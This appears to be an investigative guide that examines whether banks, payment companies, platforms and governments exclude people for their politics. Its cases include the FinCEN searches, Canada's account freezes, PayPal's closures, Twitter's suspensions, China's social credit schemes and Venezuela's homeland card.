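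The March report suggests that the bank passed on data about "potentially thousands" of customers. In December, the House Judiciary Committee reported that Peter Sullivan, the FBI official who dealt with the banks, later recalled that 211 people had met all three criteria. Bank of America refused to produce the filing even under subpoena, arguing that the law on suspicious activity reports forbade it, so the figure of 211 depends on Sullivan's memory.

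The FBI eventually withdrew the information from its field offices. Jensen said the leads "lacked allegations of federal criminal conduct", and the director, Christopher Wray, said the bureau wanted to avoid even the appearance of overreach. A former FinCEN official defended searching a small group of transactions that shared certain features. He accepted that this would be "overly inclusive" but said it "makes it manageable". This is a fair description of how searches for rare offenders work, but he was also conceding that most people in the group would be innocent.

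Sullivan could not recall any institution that declined to file reports, although Standard Chartered twice asked for a subpoena before giving more detail. Banks were therefore under pressure, even if the reports were formally voluntary. The evidence shows surveillance of customers, some of it by political keyword, but neither staff report documents an account closure that resulted from the search terms. To establish whether the searches led to closures, an investigator would need to trace the 211 people's accounts over the following year and compare them with those of similar customers whom the search missed.

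### Frozen accounts in Canada

In early 2022 lorry drivers and their supporters blocked several border crossings and streets in Ottawa to protest against Covid-19 restrictions. On 14 February the Canadian government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time. An economic order then required banks to stop serving any "designated person", broadly someone taking part in or assisting the banned protests. Banks also had to tell the police or the intelligence service about any of that person's property that they had "reason to believe" they held.

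The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) gave banks the names of several dozen people and companies. It described them as prominent figures in the protest and owners or drivers who refused to remove their vehicles, and said it had never supplied a list of donors. The order also required banks to search for designated persons themselves, so the RCMP's list does not include everyone the banks examined. Finance department officials told a parliamentary committee that banks had frozen 206 accounts holding C$7.8 million. Evidence at a later public inquiry put the total at about 280 accounts and C$8 million. Most of the freezes ended within about a week.

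The order to freeze accounts mainly targeted conduct, since it applied to people who took part in a blockade, whatever they thought about vaccines. Some people were affected by association, because freezing a joint account also cut off a spouse who might never have gone near Ottawa. Critics suspect that the government would have tolerated a similar protest for a cause it liked better. This is hard to test because no earlier government had used the Emergencies Act. Protesters blocked Canadian railways in 2020 over an Indigenous land dispute without facing such measures, but the two protests differed in scale and location.

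The courts ruled against the government without having to decide whether it disliked the protesters' views. In 2024 the Federal Court faulted it for not requiring that "some objective standard be satisfied" before banks froze accounts, as meadowlakeNOW reports. In January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the result (*2026 FCA 6*). It ruled that the government had no legal basis for invoking the Act, that the ban on assemblies violated freedom of expression, and that the banks' searches and disclosures violated the right against unreasonable search. The court called the order's implementation "ad hoc and fraught with confusion". It accepted that the government had a pressing aim, but not that the aim justified searches without a warrant or clear procedures.

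The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal against these rulings, according to CCLA's *Emergencies Act Case* (2026), a statement from the civil liberties association that brought one of the challenges. The government accuses the lower courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026) reports. Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold, but he too criticised the lack of a clear way for people to have their money released once they left the protest.

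### A US terrorist label and German bank accounts

Rote Hilfe ("Red Aid") is a German association that pays legal costs for left-wing defendants. In autumn 2025 the US State Department designated "Antifa Ost" as a foreign terrorist organisation. The name is a label for a group of people accused of attacking far-right activists in Germany and Budapest, for whom Rote Hilfe had raised money. Monroy (2026) points out in *Red Aid once again fends off debanking after US sanctions* that no organisation calls itself Antifa Ost.

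On 9 December 2025 the public savings bank in Göttingen gave notice that it would close Rote Hilfe's account. The bank argued that the designation required so many more money-laundering checks that the account had become unprofitable. It relied partly on two words that donors used as payment references, "Budapest" and "unverzagt" ("undaunted"). It is unclear whether software or an employee picked them out.

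The appeal court in Braunschweig rejected this reasoning on 17 September 2026. Prigge Recht's *Oberlandesgericht entscheidet* (2026), a statement by Rote Hilfe's lawyer, summarises the decision. The court found that the suspicion had no factual basis and that the bank had misquoted the appeals for donations. Rote Hilfe had asked for support "in the Antifa Ost proceedings", not support for Antifa Ost. The short references did not hide anything either, because an association with about 2,300 incoming payments needs a way to assign each donation to a campaign. A keyword could identify the campaign a donor supported, but finding out what the campaign paid for required reading the full text of the appeal.

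The bank had classed Rote Hilfe as a higher-risk customer since 2015 because Germany's domestic intelligence service lists it as left-wing extremist. The court noted that this had not been the reason for the closure and that the bank had not shown any further increase in risk. A court in Göttingen reached the same result in the main proceedings on 8 October, as Tageblatt's *Girokonto der „Roten Hilfe“ darf nicht gekündigt werden* (2026) also reports.

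The trigger was association, inferred from donations for people's legal defence. Hostility to left-wing opinions may have contributed, but the rulings did not depend on it, because a public savings bank needs a substantive reason to close an account. GLS Bank also told Rote Hilfe and other left-wing groups, including the German Communist Party (DKP), that it would close their accounts, but backed down after protests. *Unmut wegen Kontokündigung der GLS-Bank* (Wyputta, 2026) reports that a GLS board member later called the closures "no masterpiece". Because GLS Bank is a private cooperative, its customers would have had a weaker legal case if it had persisted.

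### How one label closes many doors

The US designation has no direct legal effect in Germany. But American companies such as Visa and PayPal must obey US sanctions, and a German bank that relies on them has reason to be cautious. A commercial watchlist spreads labels more directly, since every subscriber receives the same entry. A customer who moves to another bank may face the same allegation there.

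Suppose each of ten banks has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a charity. If the banks make independent mistakes, the chance that all ten refuse it is about one in ten trillion. If they all always follow one vendor's list, and the vendor has a 5% chance of wrongly listing the charity, the chance is one in 20. Each bank's error rate is the same in both cases, so testing the banks one by one would not reveal the difference.

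*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all of which used software from the vendor pymetrics. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. Applicants would have needed to apply for 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Yet every applicant would have passed at least one of the vendor's models if they had applied for every position.

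The study did not examine politics or banks. Watchlists could produce a stronger effect, because subscribers receive the same entry, whereas pymetrics usually trained a separate model for each client. But banks set their own thresholds and can investigate an entry before acting on it. To find out which matters more, a researcher would have to follow the same listed customers across several banks.

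One refusal can also be used to justify another. The Göttingen savings bank pointed out that other banks had declined to open an account for Rote Hilfe, but the appeal court gave this no weight because nobody knew their reasons. Those banks may simply have seen the same designation or read about the first closure. An investigator should count ten refusals based on the same entry as one piece of evidence.

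### What to request

A bank's statement that a customer "failed screening" explains almost nothing. An investigator should ask for four records, with dates and earlier versions:

- **The list entry and its source.** The entry shows the category, and the source shows whether it rests on a conviction, an official designation, a newspaper article or a campaign group's opinion. The vendor should also say when it last checked the source and which subscribers received a correction.
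- **The match log.** This should include the similarity score, the threshold, and the details that did and did not match. It should also cover alerts that analysts discarded, since without them nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate or see whether similar customers with other politics got through.
- **The keywords and merchant codes.** The investigator needs the complete list, the rule for combining terms, who supplied them, and how many alerts each one produced. An extract that shows only "MAGA" or only "antifa" can make a mixed list look one-sided.
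- **The reviewer's note.** It should say what the reviewer read, how long the review took, and why the match justified closing the account. If it merely repeats the vendor's category, the human review added little.

With these records, the investigator can remove the political word, article or association from the file and run the search again. If the alert disappears, the removed material triggered it. If it remains, the political material may still have influenced the reviewer, and the reviewer's note is more useful evidence of that than the score.

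In Britain and the EU, customers can send a subject access request to the watchlist company as well as the bank. In the US, the secrecy of suspicious activity reports does not cover the underlying transactions, so a regulator or court can ask for the payments, the search terms and the account history without asking for the report itself.

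## Judging unequal enforcement by platforms and payment companies

Banks mostly look at who a customer is. Social networks, payment companies and booking sites also look at what users post, sell and raise money for, so the material that broke a rule often also reveals the user's politics. People can therefore easily suspect the company of punishing an opinion, but proving this is hard because supporters of different parties may also behave differently online.

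### From a score to a sanction

A platform usually keeps several risk scores on each account. A fraud score draws on signs such as an unfamiliar device or a sudden jump in payments. A safety score estimates the danger to other people, such as the chance that a guest will hold a wild party in a rented flat. Software called a classifier, trained on moderators' past decisions, estimates how likely each post is to break a given rule. Confirmed breaches count against the account.

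The platform then compares the classifier's estimate with set thresholds. It might delete a post automatically if the estimated chance of a breach is above 95%, show it to fewer people while a moderator checks it if the chance is between 70% and 95%, and otherwise leave it alone. Complaints from other users can also move a post up the moderators' queue, so a campaigner with organised opponents will face more reviews.

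Users may not notice reduced visibility, often called shadow banning, where they can still post but other people stop finding their account in searches or feeds. They notice a suspension or a frozen balance at once, but can seldom tell whether a score, a list, a complaint or an employee's judgment caused it.

Airbnb has said that it scores every reservation for risk before confirming it. It also owns a patent for software that rates people's trustworthiness from their online traces, including any involvement with hate groups, though this does not prove that it uses the software. Its best-known political exclusions apparently did not come from a score. Before the far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017, Airbnb cancelled the bookings and closed the accounts of people it believed would attend. It attributed the bans to background checks and tips from users, and said these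 guests had broken their pledge to accept others regardless of race or religion. Planning to attend a rally is partly conduct, but Airbnb inferred people's beliefs from it. In January 2021, the company instead cancelled every reservation in the Washington area for the week of President Biden's inauguration, including those of Democrats coming to celebrate.

### PayPal's closures and its withdrawn penalty

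PayPal has closed accounts on both sides of politics, sometimes on the same day. In November 2018 it banned the Proud Boys, a far-right group, and several antifascist groups, including Atlanta Antifa (The Washington Times, 2018). PayPal said it did not allow people to use its services to promote hate, violence or intolerance. The closures show that the rule could be applied to both sides, but they don't show that PayPal required equally strong evidence against each.

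In 2022 PayPal closed the accounts of the British commentator Toby Young and two organisations he had founded, the Free Speech Union and the Daily Sceptic, and restored them after a public outcry. That year it also suspended Consortium News and MintPress News, two outlets critical of Western foreign policy, according to FIRE, an American free-speech group. PayPal refused to tell either outlet why. MintPress's director said that an employee read her a prepared statement that no further information would be available (Consortium News' *‘Mistaken’ PayPal Email Means CN Is Permanently Banned* (2022)). The outlets suspect a political motive. The timing, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, makes that plausible, but they have no document that confirms it.

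In September 2022, PayPal closed the account of Molly Kingsley, founder of UsForThem, a British group that campaigned against school closures and mandatory vaccines during the pandemic. It reopened the account 22 days later, after the FCA demanded an explanation. In legal correspondence before a possible lawsuit, PayPal disclosed a dossier it had compiled over several months, including passages from a book Kingsley had co-written. Attenborough (2025), in *The proof that lockdown critics were ‘debanked’ because of their views*, quotes PayPal as attributing the closure to "content published by UsForThem relating to mandatory Covid-19 vaccinations and school closures". He writes for the Free Speech Union, which has its own grievance against PayPal, but the quoted words are the company's. PayPal replied that politics does not drive its reviews.

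The admission is good evidence that PayPal closed the account because of what the group had published on a political question, but weaker evidence that PayPal favoured the other side. To show favouritism, an investigator would need to know how PayPal treated groups that campaigned for school closures, particularly any that made false claims. The dossier suggests that someone gathered material over months, but it does not show whether a score or keyword first drew PayPal's attention to Kingsley.

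The following month PayPal announced a ban on promoting "misinformation", along with anything it deemed "harmful" or "objectionable" in its sole discretion. Its policy already let it charge users $2,500 for each violation, taken directly from their accounts. After a backlash the company withdrew the update and called it an "error", according to the Washington Examiner's *PayPal polices 'intolerance,' even after free speech backlash*. Rumours soon spread that the penalty had returned. FIRE's *Did PayPal quietly bring back its financial penalty for spreading 'misinformation'?* traced them to an older clause in the user agreement against giving "false, inaccurate or misleading information", which did not appear to carry the $2,500 charge. The withdrawn ban shows only what PayPal considered doing. But the charge still applied to promoting "intolerance", a word vague enough to leave staff a lot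 of room for political judgment.

Critics also suspect that outside groups choose PayPal's targets. In July 2021 the company announced a joint research effort with the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, into how extremist movements use the financial system (ADL (2021)). Only the file on a particular account could show whether the League's views influenced the decision to close it. A month earlier, ARTICLE 19's *Open letter* (2021), which 21 other organisations signed, asked PayPal and its subsidiary Venmo for more transparency and due process. Customers other than conservatives wanted explanations too. The digital rights group EFF pointed to a lawsuit that accused Venmo of targeting payments associated with Islam or Arab nationalities, and to closures that affected sex workers' advocates.

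The crowdfunding site GoFundMe removed the Canadian lorry drivers' main fundraiser in February 2022, citing police reports of violence and other unlawful activity. It also blocked a fundraiser for The Grayzone, a news site critical of US foreign policy, and banned MintPress, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Financial censorship harms press freedom*. GoFundMe's explanation in the Canadian case concerned conduct, and an investigator could check it against the police reports and against fundraisers for other disruptive protests. An investigator could not check the explanation given to The Grayzone, because GoFundMe cited only unspecified external concerns. A risk score may have played a part in either case, but GoFundMe did not mention one in its public explanations.

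### Why Twitter suspended more Trump supporters

Individual cases can't show whether a platform treats one side worse overall. The best-known attempt to measure this is a study of Twitter, now X, that Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They identified 100,000 users who had shared US election hashtags in October 2020 and randomly sampled 9,000 of them, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. The researchers recorded what each user shared in the month before the election and checked nine months later which accounts Twitter had suspended.

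*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) reports that Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the users who shared the Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who shared the Biden one. That is roughly 880 accounts compared with 200, or 4.4 times as many.

The researchers had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, 20 each from the mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake-news categories. They also collected ratings from ordinary people, giving each party equal weight, in case the fact-checkers were biased. By both sets of ratings, the users with Trump hashtags shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. The researchers found similar patterns in seven other datasets, which covered 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

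Their argument can be set out in three premises:

1. Twitter suspended users who supported Trump more often than users who supported Biden.
2. Users who supported Trump also shared more links to low-quality news.
3. A politically neutral rule against sharing such news would therefore lead to more suspensions of Trump supporters.

Mosleh and his coauthors conclude that the unequal suspensions are not, by themselves, evidence of bias. The third premise leaves open whether Twitter's rule was neutral and whether its staff applied it fairly. Mosleh acknowledges this, writing that the analyses "do not rule out the possibility of any bias". His statement that the asymmetry "should not be attributed" to partisan bias holds only if it means that the gap alone does not justify an accusation of bias.

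A fourfold difference in links does not by itself explain a 4.4-fold difference in suspensions, because the two ratios need not match even under a fair rule. Suppose Trump supporters share four bad links each on average, Biden supporters share one, and the platform suspends anyone who shares more than three. If every user shares exactly their group's average, the platform suspends all the Trump supporters and none of the Biden supporters. If instead 10% of Trump supporters and 2.5% of Biden supporters share 40 bad links each and everyone else shares none, it suspends Trump supporters at four times the rate of Biden supporters.

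Twitter suspended people for reasons other than bad links. In January 2021, during the nine months studied, it announced that it had removed more than 70,000 accounts that promoted QAnon, a conspiracy theory popular among some Trump supporters. Twitter said it was preventing violence after the Capitol riot, but a rule aimed at one movement is easier to criticize as political than a rule about links. Only Twitter's own records could show how many suspensions each rule caused. The sample also covers politically active users during one unusual election. David Rand, one of the study's authors, said the findings do not necessarily apply to conservatives in general.

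### Could the ratings or the rule be slanted?

Reason magazine objected that the result depends on who defines "misinformation". If fact-checkers distrust conservative outlets for being conservative, the study would count a political preference as bad behaviour. The balanced panels of laypeople are a good answer to this objection. The gap in sharing also persisted when the researchers used panels made up only of Republicans, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* (2024).

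These ratings still apply to whole sites, so an accurate article from a distrusted site counts as low quality. A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), avoids that problem by looking at individual posts. It uses data from Community Notes, a system in which X users write corrections that X displays only if contributors who usually disagree find them helpful. The study found that contributors had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, and that this was not because Republicans outnumbered Democrats on X. It is hard to attribute this result to left-wing fact-checkers, although volunteers choose which posts to check and may overlook some falsehoods.

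The objection to the rule itself is harder to answer. Even if both parties agree on which sites are untrustworthy, somebody decided to punish links to them more severely than, say, insults. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, examined how more than 13 million Twitter users shared messages from members of Congress between 2009 and 2019. Liberals shared messages that a standard classifier rated as relatively more toxic. This suggests that a platform strict about hostile language and relaxed about falsehoods might sanction more liberals. The study does not show that liberals are more abusive, because few of those messages would have broken any rule.

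A platform could favour one side by its choice of rules, even if it applied each rule fairly. If executives chose a rule because it would hurt one party, that would be direct discrimination, and the evidence would be in their emails and the alternatives they rejected. If they chose it to reduce falsehoods and accepted the political effect, it would be indirect discrimination at most. In the US the distinction may not help a suspended user, since few laws prohibit discrimination by political viewpoint and *Moody v. NetChoice* treats a platform's moderation of its main feed as the platform's own speech.

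Mosleh's data cannot show whether Twitter also applied its rules unequally. Finding out would require comparing Trump and Biden supporters who had done the same things, including those who broke a rule and were not punished.

### The hidden restriction of Danny Mekić's account

Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral student, wrote a newspaper article in October 2023 against a proposed EU law on detecting child abuse material, which he thought would lead to mass surveillance. After he posted about it on X, other users told him they could not find his account, according to Leiden University's *Danny Mekić and X back in court* (2025). X had stopped suggesting his account in searches and had not told him. He was a paying customer with a Premium subscription.

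Mekić sued that month under the European small claims procedure, without a lawyer. Three weeks later X told him that its automated systems, which look for posts associated with child sexual exploitation, had restricted his account. In January 2024 X identified the post responsible and said it had lifted the restriction after a review.

Software had apparently misclassified criticism of a law on child abuse as content related to child abuse itself. The restriction affected political speech, but that does not mean X objected to his opinion. The software might also have restricted a supporter of the law who used the same words. An investigator could test this by submitting pairs of posts with nearly identical wording, one supporting the law and one opposing it.

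The Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled on 5 July that X had broken the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) by restricting the account without giving proper reasons and by failing to provide a suitable point of contact (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). The court did not need to find a political motive. X relied on a term that let it suspend paid services for any reason without notice. According to the case note *Shadowbanned on X*, the court found this term unfair and therefore not binding on a consumer, and it did not accept the aim of preventing child abuse as an excuse.

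In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) believes that Mekić's case against X produced the first ruling on shadow banning under the Digital Services Act and the first award of damages. Mekić also won under the GDPR. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that X resisted and that the Amsterdam court later upheld penalty payments against it. The case shows that one user can force a platform to disclose an automated restriction, but this can take a lot of persistence, and Mekić would not have known about the restriction if nobody had told him.

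### Notices and appeals under the Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the DSA applies to services that store users' content, including social networks. When such a service removes or demotes content, stops payments to a user or suspends an account because content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must normally notify the user no later than the day the restriction begins. The notice must state:

- what the restriction is, where it applies and how long it will last;
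- the facts behind it and, where relevant, whether someone reported the content;
- whether software detected the content or made the decision;
- which law or term the content broke, and why;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

Users of online platforms then have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Software alone may not decide the complaint. If the user loses, a certified dispute body can review the case. Its decision is not binding, and the user can still go to court. Small platforms are exempt from these appeal rules.

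Article 14 also requires platforms to enforce their terms objectively and with regard for users' rights, including freedom of expression. A platform that punished one party's insults but excused another's would have difficulty defending its enforcement as objective, though the article does not require platforms to suspend equal numbers of people from each party. Platforms must also send their notices, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Researchers can use the database to count automated decisions, but not to compare how platforms treat each party, because it has no information about users' politics.

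Article 17's notice rules generally don't cover a closed PayPal account, because an ordinary payment processor does not host content for its users. They may not cover an Airbnb ban over a guest's attendance at a rally either, since Airbnb would be reacting to something the guest did offline rather than to content on its site. People in either situation would have to rely on data protection law, national equality law or their contract.

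### The Federal Trade Commission's letters

The US has no general equivalent to the notices the DSA requires, but the FTC, its consumer protection agency, has begun to treat political exclusion as a consumer problem. In February 2025 it asked the public to report bans and shadow bans by technology platforms. That August its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned internet companies that restricting Americans at the request of foreign governments might be illegal. He named the DSA among the foreign laws that worried him.

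In March 2026 Ferguson wrote to PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard. In his letter to PayPal (FTC (2026)), he warned that refusing a customer over politics could be illegally deceptive if it contradicts the company's terms or what customers reasonably expect. It could also be illegally unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. In his letter to Visa (FTC (2026)), he extended the warning to card networks that "turn a blind eye" when their member banks exclude people for their views.

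The FTC's evidence consisted of press reports, including a *Telegraph* article on account closures that affected lockdown critics. The letters also mention Stripe's reported decision to stop processing payments for the Trump campaign's website after the Capitol riot (PYMNTS's *FTC Warns Payment Companies Against 'Debanking'*). Stripe and PayPal said at the time that they would not serve anyone who broke their rules on inciting violence, according to American Banker's *FTC warns payment giants against political debanking*. Ferguson's letter to PayPal does not mention Consortium News or MintPress, whose complaints raise the same question. Press reports can justify asking questions, but they don't establish why a company closed an account.

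Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC warning letters signal continued federal focus on debanking and financial access* (2026) observes that the FTC is as interested in process as in outcomes, particularly in whether companies follow their own terms. This gives companies a perverse incentive to promise less, because a company that reserves the right to close any account for any reason is less likely to break its terms than one that makes specific commitments. The FTC could still call such a closure unfair, but that argument became more awkward in August 2026, when the agency abandoned its "unfair discrimination" claims in other fields.

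The letters have not led to any announced case about political closures. In October 2026 PayPal disclosed an FTC investigation, but it concerns matters such as marketing, fees and purchase protections, according to Law360's *PayPal's Financial Offerings Are Under Fresh FTC Scrutiny*.

Courts have also faulted federal officials for acting against speech they disliked. According to the technology blog Techdirt, a fierce critic of Ferguson, a federal court found in spring 2026 that an FTC investigation of a transgender health nonprofit violated the First Amendment. Another court ruled against Pam Bondi, then attorney general, for pressing Meta and Apple to remove groups and apps. A company that drops a user after such pressure may be reacting to the government's politics rather than its own, so an investigator should ask for the company's correspondence with officials, whichever party is in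 power.

PayPal changed its US policy in November 2026 under pressure from both the FTC and Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group that had objected to the company's application for federal deposit insurance for a proposed bank. PayPal replaced its ban on promoting "intolerance" with one on violence and on discriminatory activity based on characteristics "protected under applicable law", and the group withdrew its objection. The old wording remains in the UK, according to Christian Today's *PayPal updates policies on 'hate' and 'intolerance'*.

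PayPal's new policy proves neither that the company used to discriminate against conservatives nor that it has stopped, though Delamater (2026), in *Victory*, presents the change as the end of such discrimination. PayPal's new public statement that it bases decisions on account activity and not on "political affiliation", among other traits, may matter more. If an internal file showed that PayPal had closed an account because of the customer's party, the FTC could argue that this promise had deceived customers. A customer like Kingsley, whose opinions were not tied to any party, would find it harder to show that PayPal had broken it.

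## Examining government systems that score conduct or screen speech

People whom the state bars from trains, food aid or the country have nowhere else to apply, unlike someone who loses a PayPal account and can try another payment company. Accusations of political bias in government systems range from well documented to mythical, and the most persistent myth is about China.

### Three Chinese systems with one name

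The Chinese government does not give every citizen a single score, though many people outside China believe that it does and that software lowers the score when someone criticises the Communist Party. The phrase "social credit" covers several separate systems, and popular accounts usually mix up three of them: official blacklists, points schemes in a few cities, and commercial scores.

The best-known blacklist is the Supreme People's Court's, which since 2013 has published the names of people who do not comply with a judgment, typically by failing to repay a debt. People on the list cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets until they comply. Regulators keep similar lists, for example of companies that sold unsafe food. A blacklist involves no points, since a person is either on it or not. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from the German research institute MERICS, describes the system's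 main purpose as enforcing existing laws and regulations.

Court blacklists can still hurt government critics. Liu Hu, a journalist who had accused officials of corruption, lost a defamation case and found in 2017 that he could not buy a plane ticket, because a court had listed him for not complying with the judgment. The same rule applies to any debtor, so if politics affected the outcome, it probably did so in the defamation case or in the court's strictness about compliance. An investigator would have to study those rather than the list.

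The best-known commercial score is Sesame Credit, from Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant. It rates users of the payment app Alipay from 350 to 950, and a high score lets them hire a bicycle without a deposit. It is separate from the government's system, though journalists often confused the two. China's central bank let Ant and seven other firms prepare to become personal credit bureaus, but by 2017 it had licensed none of them, partly because of conflicts of interest.

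Only the city schemes give people points for everyday behaviour. The Stanford SCCEI research summary *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* counts such schemes in 19 of about 330 cities.

### How cities award and deduct points

Rongcheng, on the coast of Shandong province, is one of about a dozen official "model" cities. Each adult starts with 1,000 points, and the total determines a grade from AAA to D. South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system* reports that in the surrounding villages, high scorers received more rice, cooking oil and cash, and villagers lost points for littering or neglecting elderly parents.

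Yang Qiuyun, one of ten "information gatherers" in the village of Jiakuang Majia, walked around with pen and paper. According to the South China Morning Post, she recorded two points for a man who spent eight hours installing a basketball hoop, 30 for a villager who donated a television, and ten each for two people with a son in the army in Tibet.

Points for army families rewarded loyalty to the state, but no software measured anyone's opinions. Neighbours kept the records, so their likes and dislikes could easily affect a score. Journalists who visited Rongcheng in 2018 found that one neighbourhood had added its own penalties for illegally spreading religion and defaming others online. Local staff would decide what counted as defamation, which could include a fair complaint about an official as well as lies about a neighbour.

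In the most detailed study of a points scheme, Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas examined a city of one million people that they call "Meritown". They analysed its 2019 rulebook and 45 other policy documents, and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. Of the rulebook's 389 rules, 124 added points and 265 deducted them. The rulebook also listed 71 severe offences that immediately lowered a person's grade, about 18 of them political. Residents with the lowest grade faced police monitoring.

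About two thirds of the political offences involved petitioning, which means taking a grievance such as a land seizure or unpaid wages to the government. Petitioning is legal, though local officials often discourage it. A rule against it mostly penalises criticism of officials, because people who are content with the government have little reason to petition. The rule does not mention any opinion, however, and would penalise a loyal party member who petitioned as well as a dissident. The researchers found Meritown's political criterion in the text of its rules. Because they counted rules rather than penalties, their figures do not show how many petitioners lost points.

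Most of the rulebook was less political, and existing laws already covered 66% of the offences. The scoring was crude, since 300 hours of volunteering earned 50 points, enough to cancel the penalty for abusing a relative. Stanford SCCEI also reports that rural residents faced 28% of the penalties and had 6% of the opportunities for rewards, while urban residents faced 12% of the penalties and had 48% of the opportunities. An auditor who found low scores among a group of rural critics would have to account for this difference before attributing the scores to the critics' politics.

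The central government has since restricted such schemes. In 2019 the national planning agency said cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them, and guidance in December 2020 required a legal basis for penalties. In March 2025 the party leadership and the State Council issued 23 measures, and new rules on how people can clear their records took effect in April 2026. None of these documents created a national score for individuals. They make it harder for a city to invent a penalty for petitioning, but a petitioner whom the police punish for disturbing public order could still get a bad record.

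### Red health codes in Henan

The clearest Chinese case of political exclusion by software came in 2022, when officials in Zhengzhou gave red health codes to 1,317 bank depositors. The case had nothing to do with social credit. Sixth Tone notes that the authorities were supposed to reserve these codes for infected people and their close contacts.

Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that some depositors' codes were still green when they reached Zhengzhou and turned red after the authorities identified them as people with a grievance. The city's disciplinary body found that two officials had made the decision: Feng Xianbin, deputy secretary of the party committee that oversees the police and courts, and Zhang Linlin, head of the local Communist Youth League. Both held senior posts in the city's pandemic command. Three others carried out their instructions.

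The depositors outside Zhengzhou got red health codes after scanning a code that someone had sent them for a venue in the city. The state newspaper China Daily acknowledges in *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* that the reasons for the red codes had nothing to do with the epidemic.

Officials therefore added the political criterion by hand to a system whose written rules were neutral. They targeted people because they were depositors and so likely to protest, rather than because they supported any party, and some may only have wanted their savings. The finding is credible because the disciplinary body was admitting wrongdoing by the party's own officials, but the body's connection to the party also makes the finding less convincing on whether anyone more senior knew.

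Three weeks after the punishments, more depositors said that their codes had turned red. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that many of the codes turned green again as soon as their holders called a city hotline. This suggests that the red codes did not reflect a real risk of infection, but the depositors' accounts are the only evidence for this episode.

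### Venezuela's homeland card

In 2017 President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela introduced the homeland card (*carnet de la patria*), an identity card linked to a database of social benefits. The Reuters journalist Angus Berwick spoke to employees of the card system in 2018 and saw screenshots of users' data. The database, which the Chinese company ZTE helped build, recorded income, medical history and benefits, as well as party membership and whether the holder had voted.

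In 2019, many Venezuelans depended on subsidised food boxes. The UN human rights office reported that July that local branches of the governing parties, rather than state agencies, managed the lists of recipients. Interviewees told the UN that these branches monitored their political activity. Some people who lacked food said they were not on the lists because they did not support the government.

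In the May 2018 presidential election, the governing party set up "red points" near polling stations, where voters could have their cards scanned. Maduro had suggested that cardholders who voted might receive a prize. Because the ballot was secret, a scan could show that someone had turned out but not which candidate they chose. Scanning could still pressure people who feared losing their food, particularly if they doubted that the ballot was secret.

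The screenshots prove that the government recorded political data in a benefits database, but not that software used the party field to refuse anyone food. The UN's evidence points instead to local party workers, who could exclude a neighbour without consulting a database. The interviews do not show how common this was. Government supporters may also have been keener to get a card, so a survey that found more government voters among people with food boxes would not establish whether the boxes won votes or whether supporters were more likely to receive them.

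The effects of an earlier list, in Venezuela, have been better measured. In 2003 and 2004 millions of people signed petitions for a referendum to remove President Hugo Chávez. A legislator published the signatories' names, and the government's supporters later circulated Maisanta, a searchable database of voters and their political leanings. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh and three colleagues linked the database to household surveys and compared opponents' earnings and employment before and after the release. Earnings fell by about 5%, and the employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The comparison over time matters because opponents could already have differed from supporters in education or income. It shows that being identifiable as an opponent reduced earnings and employment, but not which employers or officials consulted the list.

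### How US officials selected foreign students

In January 2025 President Trump signed two executive orders that affected foreigners' speech. One sought to ensure that foreigners in the US "do not bear hostile attitudes" towards the country's culture, government or founding principles, and the other aimed to combat antisemitism. In March, immigration officers began arresting foreign students and academics who had supported the Palestinians. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued, and a nine-day trial that July produced internal files and testimony from senior officials.

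AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees'/Cross-Appellants' Principal and Response Brief* (2026) reconstructs the selection process. It is the challengers' account, but it cites the trial record and largely follows the judge's findings. The process had four steps:

1. An intelligence office in the Department of Homeland Security searched lists of suspected protesters. More than 5,000 names came from Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it considers hostile to Israel, Jews or the US.
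2. A team of analysts wrote reports on about 200 of them.
3. Another office turned reports into letters that asked the State Department to act. Its head, Andre Watson, approved every letter that reached him.
4. At the State Department, John Armstrong, the senior consular official, could revoke visas himself. For permanent residents, he sent a recommendation to the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio.

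The analysts were told to look for violence and obstruction as well as support for terrorism, so some of their criteria concerned conduct. But nobody defined "support". Armstrong testified that he had received no guidance on what counted as antisemitism either. He thought that calling Israel an "apartheid state" or urging divestment from it could be grounds for deportation. But the State Department said on its own website that criticism of Israel similar to criticism of other countries was not antisemitic.

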